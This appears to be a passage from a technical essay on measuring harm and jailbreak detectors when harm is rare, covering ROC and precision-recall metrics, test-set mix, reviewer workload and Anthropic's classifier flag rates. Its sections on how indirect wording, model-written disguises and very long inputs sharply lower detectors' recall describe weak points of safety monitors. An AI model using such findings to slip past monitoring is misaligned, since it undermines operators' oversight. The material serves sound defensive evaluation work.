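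Researchers have found such disagreements in practice. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting which members of a network are connected. On many networks, AUROC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently when the test set had ten unconnected pairs for every connected one. The paper warns that conclusions from balanced test sets may be wrong, because real networks have far more unconnected pairs. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, ranked 30 models on each of several hundred datasets by ten measures. Across all the datasets, most of which had fairly balanced classes, the average rank correlation was at least 0.81 for every pair of measures. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positive cases, many pairs had low correlations, which fits the arithmetic, although four datasets is a small sample.

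### What an AUROC of 0.99 leaves open

A number that doesn't change with prevalence can't tell an operator how many flags will be right at a given prevalence. To see how much AUROC leaves out, suppose that the scores of harmless messages and those of harmful messages both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the two means are d standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two random scores varies more than either score does. An AUROC of 0.99 requires d to be about 3.29, and the detector then has these operating points:

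| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision, 50% harmful | Precision, 0.05% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 57.9% | 99.8% | 22.5% |
| 0.05% | 50.0% | 99.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.01% | 33.4% | 99.97% | 62.6% |

To get the false-positive rate down to 0.05%, the developers have to set the threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the mean of the harmless scores. This is also the mean of the harmful scores, so the detector misses half the harmful messages. In a million messages with 500 harmful ones, it would catch 250 and falsely flag about 500 harmless ones. Its AUPRC is about 0.99 on an evenly split test set and about 0.42 at a prevalence of 0.05%.

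These figures depend on the assumption about the scores, and other detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 could do much better or much worse. One might score 98% of harmful messages above every harmless one and the remaining 2% at random, which would give it a recall of 98% at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Another detector's ROC curve might rise in a straight line to full recall at a false-positive rate of 2%. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, that detector would catch only 2.5% of the harmful messages, with a precision of 2.4%.

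Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a milder pair of this kind. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.8, but the first makes its mistakes mainly at high scores and the second mainly at low scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simulated distributions imply a recall of 0.4% for the first and 17.8% for the second.

AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the horizontal axis, which shows the false-positive rate. Half of that axis covers rates between 50% and 100%, where nobody would run a harm detector. This is Brabec and colleagues' main objection to AUROC when one class is very rare.

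### Looking at the left edge of the ROC curve

On a ROC plot 10 centimetres wide, false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1% take up a tenth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives the step from 0.01% to 0.1% the same width as the step from 10% to 100%, so readers can see where two detectors differ at usable thresholds. Saito and Rehmsmeier also tried a "concentrated" ROC plot, which stretches the low end with an exponential formula. With the setting they describe, the lower half of the axis expands to 97% of the width, but rates up to 0.05% would still occupy only about 0.35% of it, which is too little for very rare harm.

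A partial area counts only the part of the ROC curve below a chosen false-positive rate F. Its raw value is small and depends on F, so Richardson and colleagues use a rescaling by McClish that sets chance at 0.5 and a perfect detector at 1:

scaled partial area = ½ · (1 + (A − F²/2) / (F − F²/2))

Here A is the raw area, F²/2 is the area under the diagonal up to F, and F is the largest possible area. With F at 10%, the two simulated detectors that tied at an AUROC of 0.8 score about 0.57 and 0.71. The measure distinguishes them and still does not depend on prevalence.

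Richardson and colleagues used a false positive rate limit of 10% in their illustration, but at that rate nearly every flag on ordinary messages would be wrong. The limit has to be based on how many false flags the operator can handle. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes a different objection, that a partial area under the ROC curve lacks the full area's simple meaning, which is the chance of ranking a random harmful message above a random harmless one.

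Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate is easier to interpret. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) defines the height of the ROC curve this way, as the best recall that any threshold can reach without exceeding a given false-positive rate. "50% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.05%" describes a threshold setting an operator could use, and anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from it. It covers only one point on the curve, so developers may want to report recall at two or three false-positive rates. The number of harmless test messages also limits how low a rate they can measure.

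### The dispute over rare classes

Researchers have long recommended PR curves over ROC curves when positive cases are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case for this. One of their simulated detectors has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 16%. On 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, it makes 500 correct flags and 160 wrong ones. With the same 1,000 positive cases and 10,000 negative ones, it makes 1,600 wrong flags. Its precision falls from about 75% to about 25%, but its point on the ROC plot doesn't move. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that readers see a low false-positive rate and wrongly conclude that most predictions are reliable. They reviewed 33 genome studies with unequal classes and found that 22 used ROC curves and four used PR curves.

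Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that readers misjudge detectors from ROC curves when positives are rare. But a PR curve corrects this mistake only if the test set has the same class ratio as the population where the detector will work. Saito and Rehmsmeier acknowledge that test data should ideally have the original ratio. An enriched test set doesn't, and its PR curve looks as reassuring as the ROC curve. Under label shift, where the class ratio changes but the distribution of examples within each class doesn't, the ROC curve remains valid in deployment, while the PR curve has to be converted to the deployment ratio.

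Richardson and colleagues argue that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone can calculate precision from a point's two coordinates and the class ratio. They mark the same ROC point of a simulated detector at two class ratios, where its precision is 0.87 and 0.39. They answer the complaint that AUROC can't distinguish detectors that do well at high scores by recommending that one look at the curves, and use a partial area if the curves cross. The medical guidance likewise states that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and that AUPRC is lower for rare events because it measures something else. This is mathematically correct, but readers have to do a calculation that many of them will skip.

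#### Which mistakes each area counts

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attack a narrower claim, that AUPRC is the better number for comparing models whenever positive cases are rare. They rewrite both areas as averages. Put the threshold at the score of each harmful item in turn, and take the mean over all of them:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR

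AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · mean of (FPR / flag rate)

Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the detector flags few items. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a harmless item ranked directly above a harmful one, and ask how much swapping the two raises the area under each curve. The list of eight messages has two such mistakes, one in third and fourth place and the other in sixth and seventh. Correcting either raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Correcting the higher pair raises average precision from 0.83 to 0.89, but correcting the lower pair raises it only to 0.85.

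They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, and that the rarity of positives is not enough to decide it. They recommend AUROC for comparisons with no particular use in mind, and for uses where missing a case is very serious, since the threshold will then be low. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug candidates.

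The condition about fairness comes from another of their results. When positive cases are much more common in one group than in another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group with more positives. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, improving a model to raise its AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and under one procedure it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. The effect was mild on four real datasets, but clearer where the groups' positive rates differed more.

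Their literature search found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was superior for rare classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most frequently cited source was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which argues that the PR curve may be more informative but never recommends its area over AUROC. The claim still circulates. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and says that AUROC can mislead because the abundant normal samples may dominate it. This is wrong in one sense, because adding more harmless items of the same kind leaves AUROC unchanged. The valid form of the objection is that AUROC gives most of its weight to false-positive rates that are too high to use.

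#### What this means for harm detectors

McDermott and colleagues' advice to prefer AUROC when misses do serious harm doesn't fit a detector that scans all traffic. Missing a suicidal message may do very serious harm, but a false-positive rate of 5% would still mean about 50,000 false flags in every million messages. The operator therefore has to set a high threshold, and correcting the ranking of low-scoring messages doesn't change what the detector flags.

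AUPRC from an enriched test set doesn't solve this, because enrichment removes most of AUPRC's emphasis on high scores. For the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99, AUPRC on an evenly split test is about 0.009 short of 1, and roughly 70% of that shortfall comes from the last tenth of recall, where the threshold is lowest. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the last tenth accounts for only about 17% of the shortfall. A developer who selects models by AUPRC on the balanced set therefore mostly rewards improvements at thresholds that nobody will use. Recall at an acceptable false-positive rate avoids the problem, as does a PR curve recalculated for the expected prevalence.

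Neither the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) nor the area under the precision-recall curve measures calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point about AUROC in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 would leave the ranking and both areas unchanged, but a message with a predicted risk of 50% would now have one of 25%. The old threshold would then flag different messages.

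### Precision at a fixed class ratio

Siblini and colleagues wanted a measure that shows the cost of false positives, as precision does, and can still be compared across datasets. Their motivating case was a fraud detector whose AUPRC declined over a period in which fraud also became rarer. From the AUPRC alone, they couldn't tell whether the detector had become worse. Their solution is to choose a reference prevalence π₀ and calculate precision as if every test set had it. If the test set has a harmful share of p, with TP true flags and FP false ones:

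fixed-ratio precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = p(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − p))

The weight w is the number of times to count each false flag. The detector in the opening example made 900 true flags and 10 false ones on an evenly split test. With π₀ at 0.05%, w is 1,999, and the fixed-ratio precision is 900 ÷ (900 + 19,990), or 4.3%. Bayes' formula gives the same precision, but this calculation uses the test counts directly.

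Siblini and colleagues call their formula calibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities. An older method for the same purpose randomly discards cases until the test set has the desired class ratio, then averages the results over many repetitions. On credit-card transactions with 0.17% fraud, they compared the formula with 1,000 such repetitions at several reference ratios and got very similar values. The formula needs no repetitions and uses all the data.

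F1 and AUPRC can be computed at a fixed class ratio in the same way. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) computes F1 this way so that the share of positive examples in a dataset doesn't affect the score.

The result depends on the choice of π₀. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes a version that weights all classes equally. This is useful for comparing classifiers across datasets, but with two classes it amounts to setting π₀ at 50%, so for a harm detector it would give the same inflated precision as an evenly split test. Siblini and colleagues found that on their four datasets with very rare positives, measures fixed at 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like the original precision-based measures. They advise keeping π₀ close to the real prevalence. For a system not yet in use, they suggest the lowest prevalence the developers expect, which gives the worst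 case. They also propose writing an agreed π₀ into contracts with clients, because the fraud rate can change greatly from day to day.

### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to AUPRC for a different reason. The area takes the ordinary average of precision values, while F1 is a harmonic mean, so the two use incompatible scales. In their experiments, AUPRC could easily favour a model with a lower expected F1. They replace both axes with "gains", where π is the share of positive cases in the test set:

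precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) · precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) · recall)

Each gain is 0 when the original measure equals π and 1 when it is perfect. The area under the new curve is related to the expected F1. Points on the curve can be joined by straight lines, as on a ROC plot. On an ordinary PR plot, the correct path between two points is usually curved, so a straight line can misstate the area. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, reimplements the method because the original code had known faults and had not been maintained for years.

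The precision axis no longer depends on prevalence, but the recall axis now does. Williams shows this by rewriting both gains in terms of the error rates:

precision gain = 1 − FPR/TPR

recall gain = 1 − r · (1 − TPR)/TPR

Precision gain is one minus the inverse of the likelihood ratio. For the example detector it is 1 − 1/90, or 0.989, whether harmful messages make up half the set or 0.05% of it. The detector's recall gain is 0.889 on the evenly split test set and 0.99994 at 0.05%. Ordinary recall is 90% in both cases, so the transformation makes the recall axis depend on the class ratio.

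This makes the curves hard to use for very rare harm. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a detector that catches only 10% of harmful messages has a recall gain of 0.9955, so on a plot it would look almost the same as one that catches 90%. Siblini and colleagues show similar crowding near 1 on fraud data with 0.3% positive cases, and they consider the area under the gain curve hardly usable when classes are that unequal.

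## When recall and the false-positive rate change too

Recalculating precision for a new prevalence assumes label shift, which requires the harmful and harmless items in the test set to resemble those in traffic. For an item x with class y, P(y) may change but P(x | y) must stay the same.

For a single threshold, it is enough to meet a weaker condition, that the same share of each class scores above the threshold in the test set as in deployment. Two quite different sets of messages could meet this condition by chance, but developers have no reason to count on that. They often choose difficult cases, have a language model write them, or collect whatever moderators have already found. Each of these choices can change the error rates and make the precision estimate too low or too high.

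### The mix of harmless items

A detector rarely has the same false-positive rate on every kind of harmless message. Its overall rate is a weighted average:

FPR = w₁·FPR₁ + w₂·FPR₂ + …

Each weight w is the share of harmless items that belong to that kind, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of hard harmless examples, such as genuine fraud warnings from banks, and 0.1% of ordinary messages. If the harmless part of the test set contains equal numbers of both, the false-positive rate is 2.55%. If hard examples make up 1% of the harmless messages in traffic, the false-positive rate in traffic is 0.149%. With a recall of 90% and a prevalence of 0.05%, precision is 1.7% using the test set's false-positive rate and 23% using the rate in traffic.

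On a test set that is half harmful, this detector would have a precision of 97%. A developer who corrected that figure for prevalence alone would expect 1.7% in deployment, less than a tenth of the actual precision. The developer would also expect about 25,500 false flags per million messages, when the actual number would be about 1,490.

The right answer depends on how common hard examples are in traffic:

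| Hard examples among harmless messages | False-positive rate | Precision at 0.05% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.105% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.149% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 2.55% | 1.7% |

The table also shows that predicted precision is too high when the harmless test items are too easy. Developers who test only on everyday messages would measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% and predict a precision of 31%. If the detector then runs on a bank's customer-service chat, where perhaps a tenth of the harmless messages discuss fraud, precision would be 7.1%. To predict precision accurately, developers need a separate false-positive rate for each kind of harmless message and an estimate of how common each kind is. It is much easier to estimate how common each kind is than to estimate the prevalence of harm. If hard examples make up 1% of traffic, 2,000 random messages will contain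 about 20 of them.

A published average false-positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of harmless prompts. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tested HERALD, a detector that uses a language model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt. They ran it with four models on seven collections of harmless prompts. The average false-positive rate was between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the model. The rate was between 2.9% and 6.1% on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and zero on programming tasks and school mathematics.

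That average gives each collection a weight of one seventh, which is unlikely to match any real product's traffic. For the worst of the four models, assuming 90% recall and 0.05% prevalence, the average false-positive rate of 1.4% would give a precision of 3.1%. If all the traffic resembled Alpaca, precision would be 0.7%. The figures come from the developers' own workshop paper, but the spread between collections is large enough to matter even if the individual rates are somewhat off.

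The differences can be far larger when a detector moves to a new kind of input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. One detector, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. On the harmless outputs of the software tools that agents use, it flagged 30.1% in one benchmark and 66.9% in another, although the flagged outputs contained no instructions. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged 0.0% and 0.7% of the same outputs. The detectors ranked similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks (rank correlation 0.67), but their rates on ordinary text did not predict their rates on tool outputs.

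A detector's false-positive rate can differ even between two samples of ordinary chatbot traffic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the detectors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Karne filtered both collections the same way and made neither deliberately hard. Among other differences, 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts were in English. When harm is rare, moving from WildChat to LMSYS-Chat-1M would therefore cut precision to between just over a quarter and a half of its former value.

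Developers can also test on the wrong kind of harmless item. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false information in an AI agent's memory. The researchers first measured its false-positive rate on sessions in which an attack had been planted but had leaked no data. In a follow-up with 13 models, they used ordinary sessions, in which the agent had to recall facts such as meeting times and email its team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email, and no others. Some models routinely consulted memory first, so the false-positive rate depended on which model the agent ran on.

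#### Setting the threshold on hard examples

A threshold that works on one mix of harmless prompts may fail badly on another. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 activation-based detectors on 15 open models. All 38 had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts similar to the training data. The researchers set thresholds that flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in that set, then applied them to harmless prompts reworded to look suspicious, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The reported thresholds flagged 30% to 40% of the reworded prompts, while the models themselves refused only 4.5%.

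Mishra and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on hard harmless data, but their results show that the choice of hard data matters. The harmless test prompts either contained alarming words or imitated the style of attempts to get around a model's rules. When the researchers set the threshold using only the prompts with alarming words, one detector did very well on those prompts but flagged 59% of the other kind, while the models refused 4% of that kind.

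It is reasonable to compare detectors on hard examples alone, but a prediction of how many flags an operator will get should weight those examples by their share of traffic. A threshold that allows 1% false positives on hard examples alone may be much stricter than the operator needs, and it will miss harmful messages that a looser one would catch.

### The mix of harmful items

Recall is likewise a weighted average over kinds of harmful item. Blatant cases are usually easier to detect. They are also easier for developers to find or invent, so test sets tend to contain too many of them.

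Karne measured how much wording matters. He took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model write the missing versions, so that each request existed in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording that asked for the same thing. Four detectors that classify text, with their thresholds still set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, flagged these shares:

| Detector | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
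|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Two human annotators checked 100 of the requests and judged that the three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so the contrast with the indirect wording is more reliable.

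Of the original benchmark requests, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and 14 were indirect. Applying Llama Guard 3's rate for each type to that mix gives a recall of about 84%. If half of the harmful requests in traffic were indirect and the rest were evenly split between blunt and direct, recall would be about 50%. The real proportions are unknown, but people who want to avoid attention have a reason to be indirect.

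At a prevalence of 0.05% and a false-positive rate of 1%, this drop in recall would lower precision from 4.1% to 2.5%. The larger effect would be on the amount of harm missed. Of the 500 harmful messages in a million, the detector would miss about 250 instead of about 80.

The missed requests may also be the ones that matter most. Gemma 4, the chatbot in Karne's main experiment, answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those the chatbot refused and only 4% of those it answered. An operator who uses the detector to stop harmful answers benefits mostly from catching requests the chatbot would answer, and overall recall is a poor measure of how often the detector catches those.

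Training a detector to catch more harmful requests can also make it flag more harmless ones. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful requests in all three wordings and reset its threshold to 1% on WildChat. Recall on held-out indirect requests that the chatbot had answered rose from 24% to 98%. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the false-positive rate was 0.7% with the original wording but 16.1% when the prompts were reworded to be indirect. A test on ordinary harmless prompts alone would have missed this. When he added harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data, the false-positive rate on the indirect ones fell to 1.1%, and recall was still 89%.

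Artificial test cases can inflate recall if they are more uniform or explicit than real ones. Tuzhykov's detector, for example, had lower recall on a small group of cases from an unfamiliar family of language models. Old cases can also inflate recall, because people who send scams or try to misuse a chatbot change their methods once the old ones stop working.

A study of Google's Gemini models suggests how much recall can fall when harmful requests are disguised in new ways. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's activations, on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further work caught 91% of short, undisguised harmful requests and 98% of harmful requests disguised with publicly known methods, but only 58% of those that another language model had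 rewritten to hide their purpose. A test set built from known methods would therefore have greatly overstated recall on the new ones.

### Long inputs

The same study shows how both error rates can change when only the length of the input changes. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts and then tested it on short and very long ones:

| Probe | False positives, short | False positives, long | Recall, short | Recall, long |
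|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 86% | 0.9% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90% | 12% |
| A variant of MultiMax | 1.1% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 91% | 97% |

The last three probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, the attention probe misses nearly nine in ten harmful requests, and the MultiMax variant flags more than four in five harmless prompts.

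These failures may come from how each probe combines evidence across a prompt. The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A short harmful request barely changes that average when hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens surround it. The attention probe uses a weighted average, which harmless tokens can dilute in a similar way. MultiMax takes the highest scores instead, so the harmful request still counts, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain a high-scoring token. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

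A small share of long prompts can cause most of a detector's false positives. If 5% of harmless prompts were long, the MultiMax variant's overall false-positive rate would be 5.2%, and about four fifths of its false flags would come from the long prompts. These percentages may not carry over exactly to real conversations, since the researchers made the long prompts by adding large amounts of public code to short requests. The long prompts also averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far more than a typical chat.

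Training on long prompts is another solution. An attention probe trained this way caught 99% of long harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless ones. But training it cost 22 times as much, which is one reason developers may train and test mainly on short inputs.

Among hard harmless examples, the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate questions about computer security and 11.5% of multi-turn conversations on the subject. The false-positive rate on short harmless prompts would be 3.7% if half of them were hard and 0.76% if 1% were. In the second case, ordinary prompts would produce over 90% of the false flags, even though the probe is almost ten times as likely to flag a hard one.

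### Test sets built from a detector's own flags

Cases confirmed by moderators are a convenient source of harmful test items, but using them can make recall meaningless. Of the 500 harmful messages in a million, the example detector flags 450. Moderators confirm those, but nobody reads the other 50 because the detector did not flag them. If the developers put the 450 confirmed messages in a test set and run the same detector at the same threshold, it flags all of them, and the measured recall is 100%.

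Measured recall would also be 100% if the detector had caught only 150 of the 500 harmful messages. It would be the same whatever the true recall is, and collecting more confirmed cases doesn't help. The measured false-positive rate can be just as misleading. The detector flags all the harmless test items again if they are messages that moderators cleared after a flag, and none of them if they come only from unflagged messages.

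In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of Bluesky posts, 27 were unsafe, but the platform's system had flagged only six posts in total, so its recall was at most 22%. On a test set made up only of posts the system had already flagged, its measured recall would have been 100%. The counts are small, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a difference that large.

Using a different detector to find the harmful items helps only to the extent that the two detectors miss different items. Karne's results include 344 requests that the chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. WildGuard caught 167 of them, or 49%, and Qwen3Guard caught 99. His counts for the pair imply that both detectors caught about 88 of the same requests. If developers had used Qwen3Guard's flags to collect the harmful cases, they would have measured WildGuard's recall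 as about 88 out of 99, or 89%. Karne also found that, at a shared false-positive rate of 1%, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

Building a test set from a detector's failures has the opposite effect and understates its recall. Majumdar and colleagues' set of unlabelled posts contains only harmful posts that Bluesky's system missed, so that system's recall on it is zero. A new detector could catch half of these posts and seem a great improvement, yet still miss many that Bluesky's system catches. To estimate recall in traffic, developers need harmful items from a source that doesn't depend on any detector's output, such as a random sample.

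### Severity, definitions and the evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied these problems for decades as spectrum effects, in which a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity depend on which patients take it. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues, 2013) examined 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of diagnostic tests. Within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by up to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence. The relationship with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23. Overall, specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

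The researchers attribute these changes to factors that affect both prevalence and accuracy, such as the kinds of patients in a study. Prevalence itself probably doesn't cause them. Family doctors refer patients with suspicious symptoms to hospitals, so hospital patients are more likely to have the disease. Those without it are also more likely to have another condition that resembles it, which produces more false positives. Hospital patients may also have more advanced disease, which is often easier to detect. A doctor who expects to find disease may call more scans positive.

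Some of the variation may come from how researchers run their studies. If only patients with a positive result get the definitive examination, the study misses many false negatives, just as a test set built from flags does. Errors in the definitive diagnosis can also make accuracy appear to change with prevalence.

Harm detectors could show the same pattern. A support forum for people in crisis has more suicidal messages than a general chatbot, but it also has more harmless messages about grief, recovery and past attempts. A false-positive rate measured on the forum would probably be too high for the chatbot, so a precision estimate for the chatbot based on that rate would be too low. A developer can't estimate the size of the difference from the medical results, since most of the 23 meta-analyses found no significant relationship and a few found large ones.

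Severity also matters because many harms are a matter of degree, and someone has to decide where harm begins. Suppose a million messages contain 100 severe cases and 400 mild ones, and a detector flags 95% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones. It also flags 1,000 messages that are clearly harmless:

| Definition of harmful | Prevalence | Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
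| Severe cases only | 0.01% | 95% | 95 | 1,240 | 7.1% |
| Severe and mild cases | 0.05% | 67% | 335 | 1,000 | 25.1% |

The detector flags the same 1,335 messages in both rows. Its 240 flags on mild cases are mistakes under the narrow definition but correct under the broad one. Widening the definition lowers recall but more than triples precision.

Developers will miscalculate precision if they take the recall from one definition and the prevalence from the other. For example, a recall of 95%, measured on severe cases, and a prevalence of 0.05% would predict 475 true flags. With the 1,000 false flags, precision would be 32%, which is too high under either definition. Developers could make the same mistake by combining OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages, which includes implicit signs, with a recall measured only on explicit statements.

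## False alarms, review work and the choice of threshold

An operator who sets a threshold decides how many false alarms to accept for each additional harmful case detected. That decision is easier when the operator expresses the error rates as reviewer hours, refused requests and wrongly suspended accounts.

### Reviewer hours

In a million messages at 0.05% prevalence, the example detector makes 450 true flags and 9,995 false ones, or about 22 false flags per true one. Suppose the platform handles a million messages a day and a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, since judging a message often means reading the ones before it. Reviewing the 10,445 flags then takes 348 hours a day. If each reviewer can read for six hours a day, the platform needs about 58 reviewers.

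Reviewers spend about 46 minutes reading for each harmful message they find. They would need just over two minutes if the detector's precision matched the 98.9% measured on the evenly split test. The detector still helps a great deal, because a reviewer who read messages at random would need about 67 hours to find a harmful one.

The daily review workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. If harmful messages became half as common, the number of flagged messages would fall by only 2%, but reviewers would spend nearly twice as much reading time for each harmful message they found.

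### Review, refusal and account action

The effect of a false flag depends on how the operator handles it. If a person reviews the flagged message, the operator pays for the reviewer's time, and a stranger reads a private message, though its writer may never find out.

Automatic refusal needs no reviewers, but it shifts the burden of false alarms to users, and nobody corrects the mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would have one refused every five days on average.

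Suspending an account is much more serious, because the user loses the whole service. If every flag led to a suspension and each came from a different person, the example detector would suspend 22 innocent people for every guilty one. The same detector might be good enough to trigger a banner with a helpline number, because a user can ignore the banner.

### The flag rate

The flag rate is the sum of the true and false flags as shares of all messages:

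flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

This is the denominator of Bayes' formula for precision, which becomes:

precision = π·TPR / flag rate

For the example detector, the flag rate is 0.045% + 0.9995%, or about 1.04%.

An operator can measure the flag rate on real traffic without labelling anything, and can use it to calculate upper limits on the false-positive rate and precision. The false-positive rate can be at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π, where π is the share of traffic that is harmful. When harm is rare, this limit is almost equal to the flag rate. Precision can be at most π divided by the flag rate, because recall can't exceed 100%. The operator can't infer recall from the flag rate alone, since a program that flags messages at random can have any flag rate.

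### Anthropic's production figures

Anthropic has published flag rates for two generations of detectors that guard Claude against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to score prompts and replies and block those that would help someone make chemical weapons. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without, a difference of 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's blog post on the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

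The figure also applies only to one topic and one choice of thresholds. A prototype that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic, and an improved version with the same scope refused about 1.74%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the result. Over the month from December 1, 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things:

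| | 2025 system | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Refusals added by the classifiers | All flagged queries |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 random conversations | One month of traffic |
| Topic | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Cunningham and colleagues also list a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design. The final design's rate was about a third lower, but even this comparison is imperfect because the two systems guarded different Claude models. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed about 43 and 8 times as much computing, respectively, and were easier to jailbreak.

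Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference is small if real attacks are rare. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a genuine attempt to get weapons information. A million queries then include ten harmful ones, and at a rate of 0.05% the system flags 500. Even if it catches all ten, the other 490 flags are false and its precision is 2%. The maximum precision would rise to 20% with one harmful query in 10,000, and to 100% with one in 2,000.

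A precision of 2% may be acceptable for this purpose, because the false flags affect only about one query in 2,000 and a miss could help someone build a weapon.

Prevalence could also quickly exceed the assumed figure, because attackers try many times. People whom Anthropic had invited to break the new system made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. Ten attackers working at that pace for one hour would add 1,140 harmful queries. Among a million harmless ones, that is a prevalence of 0.11%, more than a hundred times the assumed figure.

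### Messages, conversations and users

A false-positive rate per message can't be applied directly to conversations or users. Suppose an operator flags any conversation that contains at least one flagged message. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message and independent errors, the chance that 100 harmless messages all pass is 0.99^100, or 37%. The operator would therefore flag 63% of harmless 100-message conversations. To bring that down to 1%, the false-positive rate per message would have to be about 0.01%.

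Estimating the precision of a detector that flags users requires the prevalence among users, such as OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose every user sends 100 messages a week, and the detector catches everyone with such signs but also has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message. Only about one in 420 flagged users would then have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent.

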